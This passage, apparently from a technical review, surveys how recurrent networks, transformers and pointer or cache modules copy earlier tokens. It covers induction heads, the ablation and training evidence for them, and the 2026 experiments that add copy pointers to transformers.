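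With strings of up to 300 letters, transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. The LSTM did not learn to copy them at all, although 300 letters take only about 1,400 bits to store. When Jelassi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 50 letters, every network eventually copied them perfectly. As the strings grew longer than that, the accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. Grefenstette and colleagues had already found in 2015 that LSTMs' ability to copy does not extend to longer sequences.

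A related task separates remembering a whole text from matching a phrase in it. The network reads a sequence, then a few tokens from somewhere inside it, and must output what followed them. This is close to what an induction head does, and the LSTM and Mamba did poorly on sequences longer than those they were trained on. When the few tokens came before the sequence instead, both did perfectly at every length tested. They only had to remember those tokens until they appeared in the sequence. An induction head has the harder version of the task, because when a model first reads "mr. calloway", nothing in the text indicates that "mr." will matter later.

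Jelassi and colleagues also tested language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a passage twice, followed by the first word of a third copy. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, continued the copy far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexities than transformers of the same size, so average loss did not reflect the large difference in copying. Shuffling the words of the passage made copying worse for both kinds of model, but more so for Mamba. At 300 tokens, even the largest Mamba never reproduced a shuffled passage correctly.

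Transformers also copy imperfectly. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted a repeated run of letters into the strings, their best transformer handled runs of up to four letters but became less accurate from five onwards, which is consistent with it matching about five letters at a time. Such matching is unreliable on strings of only two symbols because they repeat themselves constantly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy these strings by tracking position instead, but concludes that training steers transformers away from that method.

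### Heads that match longer prefixes

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found attention heads that do this kind of matching. Their networks read 10 to 20 strings from an invented language and had to predict symbols the language allowed. A small random machine determined which symbols could come next in each language, and the test languages were new to the networks. Transformers did much better than LSTMs, Mamba and several other recurrent and convolutional designs. Except with very large amounts of training data, most of the non-transformers did worse than an n-gram model that counted what had followed the same symbols earlier in the prompt.

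In one eight-layer transformer with a single head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token, which let each position carry information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. On A B C … A B, it attended to C. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head and describe it as a higher-order induction head. Such a head could handle Mary's list, where the match has to include what came before the comma.

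They also trained small classifiers to read counts from the networks' hidden states. The classifiers recovered the frequency of single symbols reasonably well from every architecture, but how often symbols had followed particular one- or two-symbol contexts was much clearer in transformers. This fits the noun-list results, where the LSTM seemed to retain something about which words had occurred but not their order.

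When Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram heads into recurrent networks by hand, the networks got better at the invented languages. The heads also cut the perplexity of 340-million-parameter models on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. These heads use a fixed attention pattern based on exact matches, so they are close to an n-gram cache inside the network.

### Recurrent networks in 2026

Many newer recurrent networks use linear attention, which keeps queries, keys and values but removes the softmax. The state is then a matrix S to which each token adds one key-value pair:

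S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Multiplying the transposed state by a query q gives the sum of (q · k_i) v_i over all past positions i. Unlike the pairs in a neural cache, these key-value pairs all share one matrix of fixed size and interfere with one another as it fills. DeltaNet, one of the better designs for recall, reduces the interference by partly overwriting what the matrix already holds for a key.

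Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained four recurrent networks and a transformer on the same 15 billion tokens. They measured loss on second mentions of rare tokens, at least 512 tokens after the first. The recurrent networks' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the transformer's when the same token preceded both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when the preceding tokens differed. The transformer's main advantage was therefore in cases where prefix matching would work. Every network did better when the preceding token matched, so the recurrent ones may also match prefixes to some extent, though familiar phrases could produce the same effect.

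DeltaNet also copied long passages badly after ordinary training. Given a passage of 2,048 tokens and the correct copy up to each point, it predicted 56% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for the transformer. At 4,096 tokens it scored about 50%, little better than without the earlier passage. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained it further on copying alone, and its accuracy at that length rose to 99.8% with no increase in the size of its state. But its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

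Single layers trained to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096 copied about one token for every 30 numbers in their state. Each token carries 12 bits, so the layers stored 0.4 bits per number, compared with the 32 bits computers commonly use to store a number. If an LSTM stored as many bits per number, a state of 1,840 numbers would hold about 40 words from a vocabulary of 267,735. This estimate is rough because an LSTM updates its state differently, but it is well above the ten nouns on Mary's longest list.

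Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute much of the problem to ordinary text. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the same context, so a network gains little from learning long-distance recall. When they repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context, the recurrent networks matched the normally trained transformer on distant rare pairs, though their general prediction became slightly worse. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) also attributes the problem more to training difficulties than to limits on what these networks can represent.

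In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of 24 architectures on the same 16 tasks, including copying 128 random tokens. Transformers and several relatives of DeltaNet copied best, ahead of the state-space models and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the simpler, related GRU. On tasks such as keeping a running total modulo 10, the LSTM and GRU did far better than the transformers, which almost never got a whole sequence right.

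Developers now often combine recurrence with attention. Qwen3.5, for example, has three layers of a DeltaNet variant for every layer of attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests such models by erasing either the stored attention vectors or the recurrent state after they read a context and before they answer a query. It concludes that the models can't use the recurrent state as a memory for looking up particular items, which leaves that job to attention.

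## Induction heads: the circuit, the tests and the comparison with caches and pointers

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no state that carries information about earlier words forward. Before the first attention layer, the vector at each position represents only the token there and, in some designs, its place in the text. To continue "mr. calloway said mr." by prefix matching, the network first has to record that "calloway" came after "mr." Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how small transformers do this. Their networks had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, which in ordinary transformers alternate with attention and process each position separately.

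### Two heads working one step apart

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each position, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. The circuit needs two heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. The vector at "calloway" then encodes both the current token, "calloway", and the previous one, "mr." The head writes the previous token's identity into different dimensions from the current token's, so a later head can read either one alone.

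In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote about each preceding token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds another head's keys. At the second "mr.", the query matches the key at "calloway", which was made from the preceding "mr.". The value there comes from "calloway", so the head's output raises that word's logit.

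Suppose that a match scores 5 and a mismatch 0. Suppose also that the special marker at the start of every text scores 3:

| Position | Predecessor | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| start marker | none | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
| mr. | start marker | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| calloway | mr. | 5 | 148.4 | 0.865 |
| said | calloway | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| mr. | said | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |

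If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, "calloway" gains 0.865 × 5, or about 4.3. That multiplies its odds by about 76. If the rest of the network gave it a probability of 0.02, that probability would rise to about 0.61.

When the model reaches the word "said", there is no earlier "said" to match. With the same scores, the start marker would get 0.87 of the attention. Elhage and colleagues found that real induction heads behave this way when they have no match. The value vector at such a position is small, so the head has very little effect on the prediction.

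### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a single attention layer, the score for an earlier position depends on the present token, the earlier token and perhaps their positions, but not on the earlier token's neighbours. In the text "mr. calloway met dr. smith and mr.", the query at the final "mr." is compared with the keys for "calloway" and "smith", and neither key contains the title before the name. The network could favour "calloway" only if it had learned from other texts that "mr." goes with that surname. More heads in the same layer would not help, because they run in parallel and can't use one another's output.

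One-layer networks still copy a good deal. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer network were mainly copying. These heads attend to earlier words that could plausibly follow the current one and make those words more likely, much like a unigram cache limited to plausible next words. Where a head attends is determined separately from how the attended word affects the prediction, which causes some odd errors. If one head uses an earlier "keep" to predict both "in mind" and "at bay", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

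The hardest test of the two-layer network used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, although the network could not have learned the order of the random tokens from its training text.

The weights were consistent with this account. Multiplying the matrices along a path through the network gives one large matrix that relates every token to every other. A matrix in which tokens mostly raise their own scores tends to have positive eigenvalues. For all the induction heads, the eigenvalues were strongly positive on both the path that matches tokens and the path that copies them. Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues don't strictly prove copying, since one can construct exceptions.

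The two-head circuit is the simplest version, and even this small network's circuit was more complicated. After publication, the group found a bug in the software behind one of its diagrams. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

GPT-2 seems to contain a different circuit with the same effect. According to Olsson and colleagues, one of its earlier heads attends from the second "mr." to the first and copies that token's position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. This works only in networks that add position information to each token's vector, as GPT-2 does.

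### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to study networks too large for this kind of tracing, so they defined induction heads by what the heads do on repeated random tokens, a test that can be run on any transformer. But a head that passes the test in a large network need not use the two-head circuit, and it may behave differently on ordinary text.

The group analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. As training went from about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Predictions had largely stopped improving after the first 50 tokens of a text before this window, but kept improving past that point afterwards. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the change left a visible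 bump in the overall training loss. One-layer networks developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The two changes may have happened together because they share a cause. The networks could have been learning at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible. The timing is also less precise for the large networks, because the group had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small network.

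A change to the architecture gave a better test. In what Olsson and colleagues call smeared keys, each head mixes the key at position j with the key just before it:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Training sets α, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. When that number is near 0, the position of "calloway" gets the key of "mr.", so one layer is enough for prefix matching. One-layer networks with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer networks lacked, and two-layer networks with smeared keys developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer networks.

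This counts against the common-cause explanation, at least for small networks. A one-layer network can't pass information from one attention layer to another, but the improvement still appeared once the keys could shift by one position. In a large network, other circuits might also contribute or take over later in training.

### Removing heads

The group's strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head from a snapshot of a small network. In networks without feed-forward layers, induction heads appeared to account for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the sudden rise to the end of training.

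Olsson and colleagues removed a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but left the later heads' attention patterns unchanged. This method can't show how important previous-token heads are, because those heads matter by affecting where a later head attends.

Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, probably because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or by copying. Damage to the general prediction raises the loss early in a text, and copying makes up for part of it later. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which is the measure of in-context learning, can therefore widen while the network gets worse.

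The group had no ablations for its largest networks. It graded its best evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

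The last entry rests partly on the similarity between small and large networks. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens settled at about 0.4 nats whatever the network's size, which would be a coincidence if large networks worked very differently. But larger networks have more heads, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other circuits could form at the same time and account for more of the improvement.

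They also looked for induction heads with wider abilities in the 13-billion-parameter network. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the corresponding words when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another could match lines built on the same template, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differed, and put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. They suggested that such heads complete patterns by similarity, with exact copying as a special case. They picked out these few examples, which show that a head can do both exact copying and looser matching, but not how often this happens.

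### How much the simple rule explains

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran independent tests on two-layer attention-only transformers. Adam Scherlis described them in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this recovered. The figure would be 100% if the idealised pattern did everything the real head did.

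For the previous-token head, a rule of attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the start marker and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches (A B C … A B) recovered a further 10%.

So the previous-token head behaves almost exactly as its name suggests, but about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from something not covered by the rules. This shortfall is notable because these were the simplest networks that can contain the circuit. Scherlis also found that the induction head's output raised the scores of both the token it attended to and tokens similar in meaning.

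### What research since 2025 has changed

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads also explain in-context learning in the narrower sense of picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. They used 12 transformers with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and put ten examples in each prompt.

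Heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function vector scores, and vice versa, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, then removed function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function vector heads still reduced it greatly. During training, some heads behaved like induction heads first and later became function vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction.

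The result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 claim, which was about the gap in loss. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind did no more damage than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong results Olsson and colleagues reported for small networks, but the architectures and ablation methods differed.

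Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, removed the incentive to copy by training a one-billion-parameter transformer without loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet on tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, it did better on 13 of the 21 tasks with a significant difference. On tasks that require picking the answer out of the prompt, it did worse on 17 of the 19 with a significant difference.

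The same model became worse at predicting the 500th token than the 50th. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, this model benefited from context slightly more than the ordinary model did, and the benefit grew gradually during training. The sudden rise reported in 2022 seems to reflect mostly verbatim repetition. The overall loss should be interpreted with some caution, because the model had lost some of its ability to repeat text and had also learned to avoid repeating it.

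The 31.7% figure is also an upper limit on how often a bigram cache, one of the older methods, could predict the next token in such text, because the cache can only be right when the next word has followed the current word before.

Other work has found that the copying itself is split between different heads. Researchers at Northeastern University's Bau Lab studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the next word was "windowpane", which one model splits into three tokens, token induction heads attended to the first token, "window", while concept induction heads attended to the last, "ane", where a transformer tends to gather the meaning of the whole word.

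Removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation largely intact. Verbatim copying survived the removal of concept heads, which damaged translation and synonym matching. The results were less clear in one of the four models. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop more compactly. Bau Lab found little overlap between the two sets of heads, so the multilingual head reported in 2022 may have been an unusual case, and the random-token test is likely to miss many heads that copy meaning.

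Even verbatim copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models. Each had at least one head that scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on prefix matching, while a random head scored about 0.01. In the smallest model, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the feed-forward layer next to it lowered the score by 2.16. A whole layer is a much bigger part of the network than one head, so the comparison doesn't make the head unimportant, but it does mean that the head is not the complete mechanism. Models with higher prefix-matching scores did not reliably benefit more from context.

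Induction heads remain a standard finding. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents the two-head circuit as sufficient in a two-layer network, but notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that networks rely more on induction heads when engineers deepen them by copying trained layers or run some layers repeatedly. It also reports that function vector heads again appeared later in training than induction heads.

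### The comparison, term by term

The table sets the minimal two-head circuit beside the earlier copy modules:

| | Bigram cache | Neural cache | Pointer sentinel model | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | counts of word pairs | each word with the state before it | each word with the state after it | a key and a value for each token |
| What it matches | latest word with earlier words | present state with earlier states | learned query with earlier states | present token with each token's predecessor |
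| What it outputs | word probabilities | word probabilities | word probabilities | additions to the logits |
| Without a match | no prediction, unless blended with a unigram cache | still spreads its full weight over stored words | sentinel returns probability to the LSTM's prediction | attention rests on the start marker and adds little |
| What training sets | usually its weight in the mixture | nothing in the cache; researchers tune two numbers | the query, the sentinel and the LSTM | the matching, the copying and the previous-token head |

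The cache of Grave and colleagues pairs the state after the first "mr." with "calloway". An induction head has the same pair at the position of "calloway", where the key represents "mr." and the value represents "calloway". The two descriptions differ only in where they place the pair. Smeared keys make the resemblance clearer because, when σ(α) is 0, they attach each key to the following token's value. This is the neural cache's storage rule inside an attention layer.

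D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, provide a formula that connects all these methods. They proved that a two-layer transformer can weight each earlier token according to how much of its preceding context matches the present one. For matches of a single token, and without a start marker, the formula reduces to

p(w) = (e^β · M(w) + U(w)) / (e^β · M + U)

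M(w) is the number of times that w followed an earlier copy of the current token, and U(w) is the number of times it followed any other token. M and U are the totals over all words. With β at 0 this is a unigram cache, and as β grows it becomes a bigram cache. In "mr. calloway said mr.", one word followed "mr." and two words followed other tokens. With β = 2, "calloway" gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2), or 0.79.

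That is exactly what the neural cache gave it with θ = 2 and idealised states. The two agree because the idealised states were identical after the same word and at right angles after different ones, so comparing states amounted to comparing words. With a real LSTM's states, the result would be different.

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the previous two. The networks learned attention patterns close to the formula's. In one version of the task, where the latest symbol was informative by itself, they gave partial matches some weight and favoured those that agreed on that symbol. Jelinek and colleagues blended matches of different lengths in their 1991 cache for much the same reason. The transformer's version adjusts the blend to each sequence and can use matches with a gap in them. The task is much simpler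 than English and the network had only two layers, so the results are evidence of what the circuit can learn to compute, not of what it does in a large model.

### What recurrence and the sentinel correspond to

When an LSTM reads "calloway", its state already holds "mr.", at least partly, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. The pointer of Merity and colleagues is closer to the induction head in this respect than the neural cache is, because it takes both the state to match and the word to copy from the same position. It therefore matches prefixes only if its matrix W learns to pick out the trace of the preceding word.

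An LSTM's state contains information about many earlier words, mixed with a forecast of the next one, but it represents the preceding word less exactly than a previous-token head does. This mixing lets a neural cache treat "chairman" and "mr." as similar, but the rest of the context can also weaken a match between two occurrences of the same word. A previous-token head retrieves only the preceding token and keeps it separate, so the minimal circuit matches cleanly but uses very little context. To match a longer phrase, a transformer needs heads that retrieve more of the context.

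The start marker corresponds fairly precisely to the sentinel, a learned vector s whose score is q · s. Nothing precedes the start marker, so a transformer gives it the same key in every text. Its score is therefore also the dot product of a changing query and a fixed vector, and it enters the same softmax as the scores of the earlier words. When no earlier word matches the query well, attention can go to the sentinel or the start marker without doing harm.

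That attention has a different effect in each case. Merity and colleagues designed the sentinel as a gate, so its share of the attention directly multiplies the LSTM's vocabulary prediction. In an induction head, that attention only reduces what the head adds to a prediction that the rest of the network makes anyway. In the formula of D'Angelo and colleagues, attention on the start marker acts like a small extra count for every symbol, because their construction has no other source of predictions.

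### Where the likeness ends

An induction head adds to a word's logit, so its effect on the word's probability depends on what the rest of the network predicts. With the scores from the first table, the head multiplied the odds of "calloway" by 76, which raised its probability from 0.02 to 0.61. If the rest of the network had given the word a probability of only 0.001, the same addition would have raised it to about 0.07. A cache model mixes probabilities instead, which guarantees a copied word a minimum probability, however low its probability under the ordinary model. A cache that put 0.865 of its probability on "calloway", with λ = 0.2, would have produced about 0.19 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

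A random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 ordinarily has a tiny probability. To raise that probability to 0.9, the induction heads together would have to add about 13.3 to the token's logit. A transformer can do this with several induction heads or larger outputs, but it has to learn them in training. A pointer or cache is built to return the exact word at the position it selects.

Later layers can also change an induction head's output before the model makes its prediction, whereas the caches and the pointer sentinel model can only return the word they stored. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers processed the output of their multilingual head, because it often attended to the right foreign word without directly raising the correct translation's score. Concept heads also pass on something more like a word's meaning than its spelling.

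The transformer also has more freedom because its keys and values are separate. The neural cache uses one vector to predict the next word, search the past and be matched in later searches. The pointer has a learned query but matches it against the LSTM's ordinary states. An induction head has separate learned matrices for its queries, keys and values, so the identity of "calloway" can have no effect on where the head attends and still determine what it copies.

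Despite these differences, the two kinds of mechanism seem to perform some of the same functions. When Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a pointer-like module attached to the output, the transformers relied on fewer induction heads.

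## Copy heads added to modern transformers

Pointers largely fell out of use in language models once transformers replaced LSTMs, because attention can already fetch any earlier token. In 2026, Godey and Artzi trained transformers with and without a pointer at the output. The pointer lowered perplexity in every transformer that predicted ordinary tokens.

### A pointer with two gates

A transformer's output layer compares the final vector at the present position, h_t, with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The pointer instead compares a query, W_Q h_t, with a key, W_K h_τ, for each position τ up to the present. A softmax over their scaled dot products gives each position a weight. As in the pointer of Merity and colleagues, a token's copy probability, p_copy, is the total weight of the positions where it occurs, and each position's key comes from the vector that the network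 computed after reading the token there.

Two gates decide how much to copy. The first is a dummy copy token in the vocabulary, which is never the right answer. The output layer gives it a probability c, which sets how much weight the pointer may have. The second is a sink, a learned key that competes with the earlier positions for attention. If its share is s, the final prediction is the usual mixture of p_vocab and p_copy, with

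λ = c · (1 − s)

In the running example, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 give λ = 0.4. If the pointer assigns "calloway" a probability of 0.81 and the vocabulary prediction assigns it 0.02, the mixture assigns it about 0.34. With the same λ, a word that has not yet occurred would lose 0.51 nats of log-probability. It would lose only 0.05 nats if the sink took 90% of the attention.

Godey and Artzi describe this mixture as close to the pointer sentinel model, in which the sentinel is the only gate. In their version, the output layer acts as a first gate before the pointer has scored any position. When generating text, the model can therefore sample a token first and run the pointer only if that token is the copy token.

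Merity and colleagues argued that a hidden state can't keep track of which words are available to copy, so the gate has to compete with the words themselves. Removing the sink tests this, because it leaves only the gate computed from h_t. In models with 135 million parameters, the sink lowered perplexity by about 0.3 points when each layer could attend only to the last 32 tokens. With windows of 512 tokens or more, it made almost no difference. The argument seems sound for a network with limited access to its past, such as an LSTM, but not for one that can attend to all of it.

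The form of the gate generally mattered little. With full attention, perplexity was 16.34 without a pointer, 15.85 with the two gates, 15.94 with a separate gate, and 15.88 with a single softmax shared by vocabulary and positions. None of the variants used a sentinel alone.

### How much the pointer helps

About 60% of the tokens in the training text, a collection of educational web pages, had already appeared in their 4,096-token context. A pointer could copy at most these tokens, and many of them must be common words that a transformer predicts well without one.

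Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the largest on 200 billion tokens. They varied the backbone, meaning the layers below the output. Some backbones had full attention, some could attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and hybrids mixed the two kinds of layer. They also tried recurrent DeltaNet layers at the smallest size. These are the average validation perplexities of the 135-million-parameter models over three random starting points:

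| Backbone | Without pointer | With pointer | Gain per token (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full attention | 16.33 | 15.83 | 0.03 |
| Window of 256 tokens | 16.89 | 16.02 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 0.03 |

These gains are much smaller than the 0.13 to 0.22 nats per word that the LSTM gained from the 2016 pointer. The datasets and units differ, but the gap suggests that attention already does most of what the pointer did for the LSTM.

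A small reduction in loss can save a lot of training, because loss falls slowly late in a run. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with a pointer reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 times faster with full or hybrid attention and twice as fast with a sliding window. The pointer added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the computation.

The pointer helped more on unfamiliar text. The small full-attention model was trained only on English, and the pointer reduced its perplexity by about 2% on English web text, 14% on Arabic and 22% on Mandarin.

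The pointer also helped models with short attention windows copy from further back. In one test, the models had to repeat a seven-digit number hidden in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. The pointer raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4% for the sliding-window model, but only from 49.7% to 54.8% for the full-attention model. The full-attention models failed completely from 16,000 tokens onwards, with or without the pointer.

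### Fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi counted induction heads using sequences of random tokens repeated once, with total lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if, in the second half of the sequence, its attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence averaged more than 0.3.

At a total length of 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with a pointer had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Each backbone has 768 heads. The pointer models copied better despite having fewer induction heads. Those with full or hybrid attention predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 nats. Assigning equal probability to all 49,152 tokens would have given 10.8,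 so the model often assigned high probability to wrong tokens, even though the repetition was well within its training context length.

The drop in the number of heads is good evidence that the pointer and induction heads do some of the same work. Once the pointer predicts repeated tokens well, induction heads would improve predictions less, so training is less likely to form them. But counting heads above a threshold is a crude measure. Several heads scoring 0.25 would not be counted, and one very sharp head counts the same as one that barely passes. In the models with a pointer, induction was usually concentrated in a single sharp head.

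The count also doesn't show that the pointer computes what an induction head computes. After "mr. calloway said mr.", the pointer could find "calloway" in two ways. It might look for a word that follows "mr.", as an induction head does, but it would still need an earlier head to supply the preceding token. Or one of the remaining induction heads might already have brought "calloway" to the current position, so the pointer would only need to find a position that holds that word. The pointer would then replace only the last step, which turns a vector back into a token.

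Removing the remaining induction heads would help separate these possibilities, because copying should survive in the first case and fail in the second. The induction analysis counts heads but doesn't remove any.

### Gradients through the output layer

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to how the training error reaches the backbone, rather than to copying itself. The error in a prediction is a vector with one number for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. As it passes back to the backbone, the output layer reduces it to D numbers, the size of h_t. In the 135-million-parameter models, V is 49,152 and D is 576. Any part of the error at right angles to the output layer's columns has no effect on the backbone at that step.

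In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this lost part in five families of language models and found that it was 95% to 99% as long as the whole error. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the surviving part still has 14% to 31% of the original length. The pointer chooses among the positions in the text instead of the whole vocabulary, so its error passes back with much less compression, especially early in a text.

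They tested the explanation in two ways, with a single run per condition. In the first, they kept the pointer but blocked its error signal from reaching the backbone. The gain fell from 0.031 nats to 0.008, about a quarter of its original size, and the average probability of the copy token fell from 0.21 to 0.05. In the second, they trained models on single bytes. The output layer loses nothing in this setting because there are only 257 possible symbols, fewer than the 576 numbers in h_t. The pointer was still used but did not improve the loss, which was 0.692 nats per byte with it and 0.691 without it.

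Both results also fit an older explanation. A pointer needs keys and queries that suit its search, and blocking its error signal stops the backbone from learning to provide them. Merity and colleagues trained their LSTM through the whole window for much the same reason. The original advantage of pointing was that the network did not have to learn a good output vector for each rare word. Bytes are never as rare as surnames, so that advantage disappears along with the compression. The models with a pointer also improved on tokens where the copy probability was close to zero, which is better evidence for a general effect on the backbone.

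A third test, on an artificial language, provides weaker evidence. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model predicted only 34% correctly, while the model with a pointer solved the task at every vocabulary size. But every earlier position holds the right answer, so the pointer succeeds whichever one it copies, and it would do so whatever caused the ordinary model's errors.

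Murugan (2026) criticised this artificial language in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, two months before the copy-paste paper. Repeating a symbol 64 times gives a network 64 predictions to learn from but only one independently chosen example. In the earlier paper's hardest setting, each symbol occurred about 300 times but in only about five separate sequences.

Murugan also questioned that paper's main experiment, which compared models of about 2 billion parameters and found that narrower output layers slowed training. Narrowing the layer changes both what the model can express and the error signal it sends back. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, Murugan kept the full layer for predictions and halved only the number of directions in which errors could pass back. Loss rose by 0.06 nats, compared with 0.18 when he narrowed the layer itself. The part of the error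 that never reaches the backbone still trains the output layer. In an even smaller model, removing that part from the output layer's updates raised the loss by 0.63 nats.

Murugan's models were tiny and had no pointer, so they can't show why the copy-paste models improved, but they do make the proposed bottleneck a less certain explanation. *To See the Unseen* (2026) points to another difficulty, which is carrying an arbitrary token's vector unchanged through many layers. Its design uses an extra attention head to add a copied vector just before the output layer. The copy takes a shorter route but still passes through the output layer, and this design also brought benefits.

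### Other ways to build copying in

*Neural Language Modeling With Implicit Cache Pointers* (Li, Povey and Khudanpur, 2020) used no attention. It added 100 units to the output layer, one for each of the last 100 positions, and applied a single softmax over the vocabulary and these units. Training rewarded the model for giving probability to the correct word or to any position that held it. To copy "calloway", the network had to infer from its current state how far back the word was. The full version also learned a score for how likely each word was to recur and added it to the unit for that word's position.

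Adding the copy module reduced an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 84.8 to 74.3, while a neural cache of 50 words reached 77.0 with the same LSTM. Part of the advantage may come from training the copy module with the network. The module never directly compares the present context with earlier ones, so recency and information about which words tend to recur are evidently enough for a large improvement on this text. The extra units also reduced transformer perplexity on Wall Street Journal text from 71.5 to 65.6.

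The same experiments make the 2016 pointer look less impressive. Li and colleagues' own version of the pointer sentinel model reached a perplexity of only 82.8 on WikiText-2, a gain of 0.02 nats over their LSTM. That LSTM was much better than Merity and colleagues' comparison LSTM, which scored 100.9. Li and colleagues also backpropagated errors through about 50 words on average instead of 100, which probably hurt the pointer's performance.

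Later designs started from the induction-head finding. Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram heads into models by hand, matching up to three preceding tokens. On ordinary text, the heads helped a transformer most of the models tested, although a transformer can learn such heads by itself. Longer matches also helped GLA, a recurrent model, whose perplexity fell by 0.7% with heads that matched only one token and by 2.6% with the full set. All these models had trained on just 7 billion tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from having the heads at the start of training.

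Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, changed attention itself, extending the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues to values as well:

new k_i = α₁ k_i + α₂ k_{i−1}
new v_i = β₁ v_i + β₂ v_{i−1}

Training sets the four numbers separately for each set of keys and values. If α₂ and β₁ are 1 and the other two are 0, one layer can act as an induction head, as with smeared keys. Xu and colleagues proved this for an idealised head. In their tests on random tokens, a one-layer network with shifting learned the task faster than an ordinary two-layer network, while an ordinary one-layer network had difficulty learning it.

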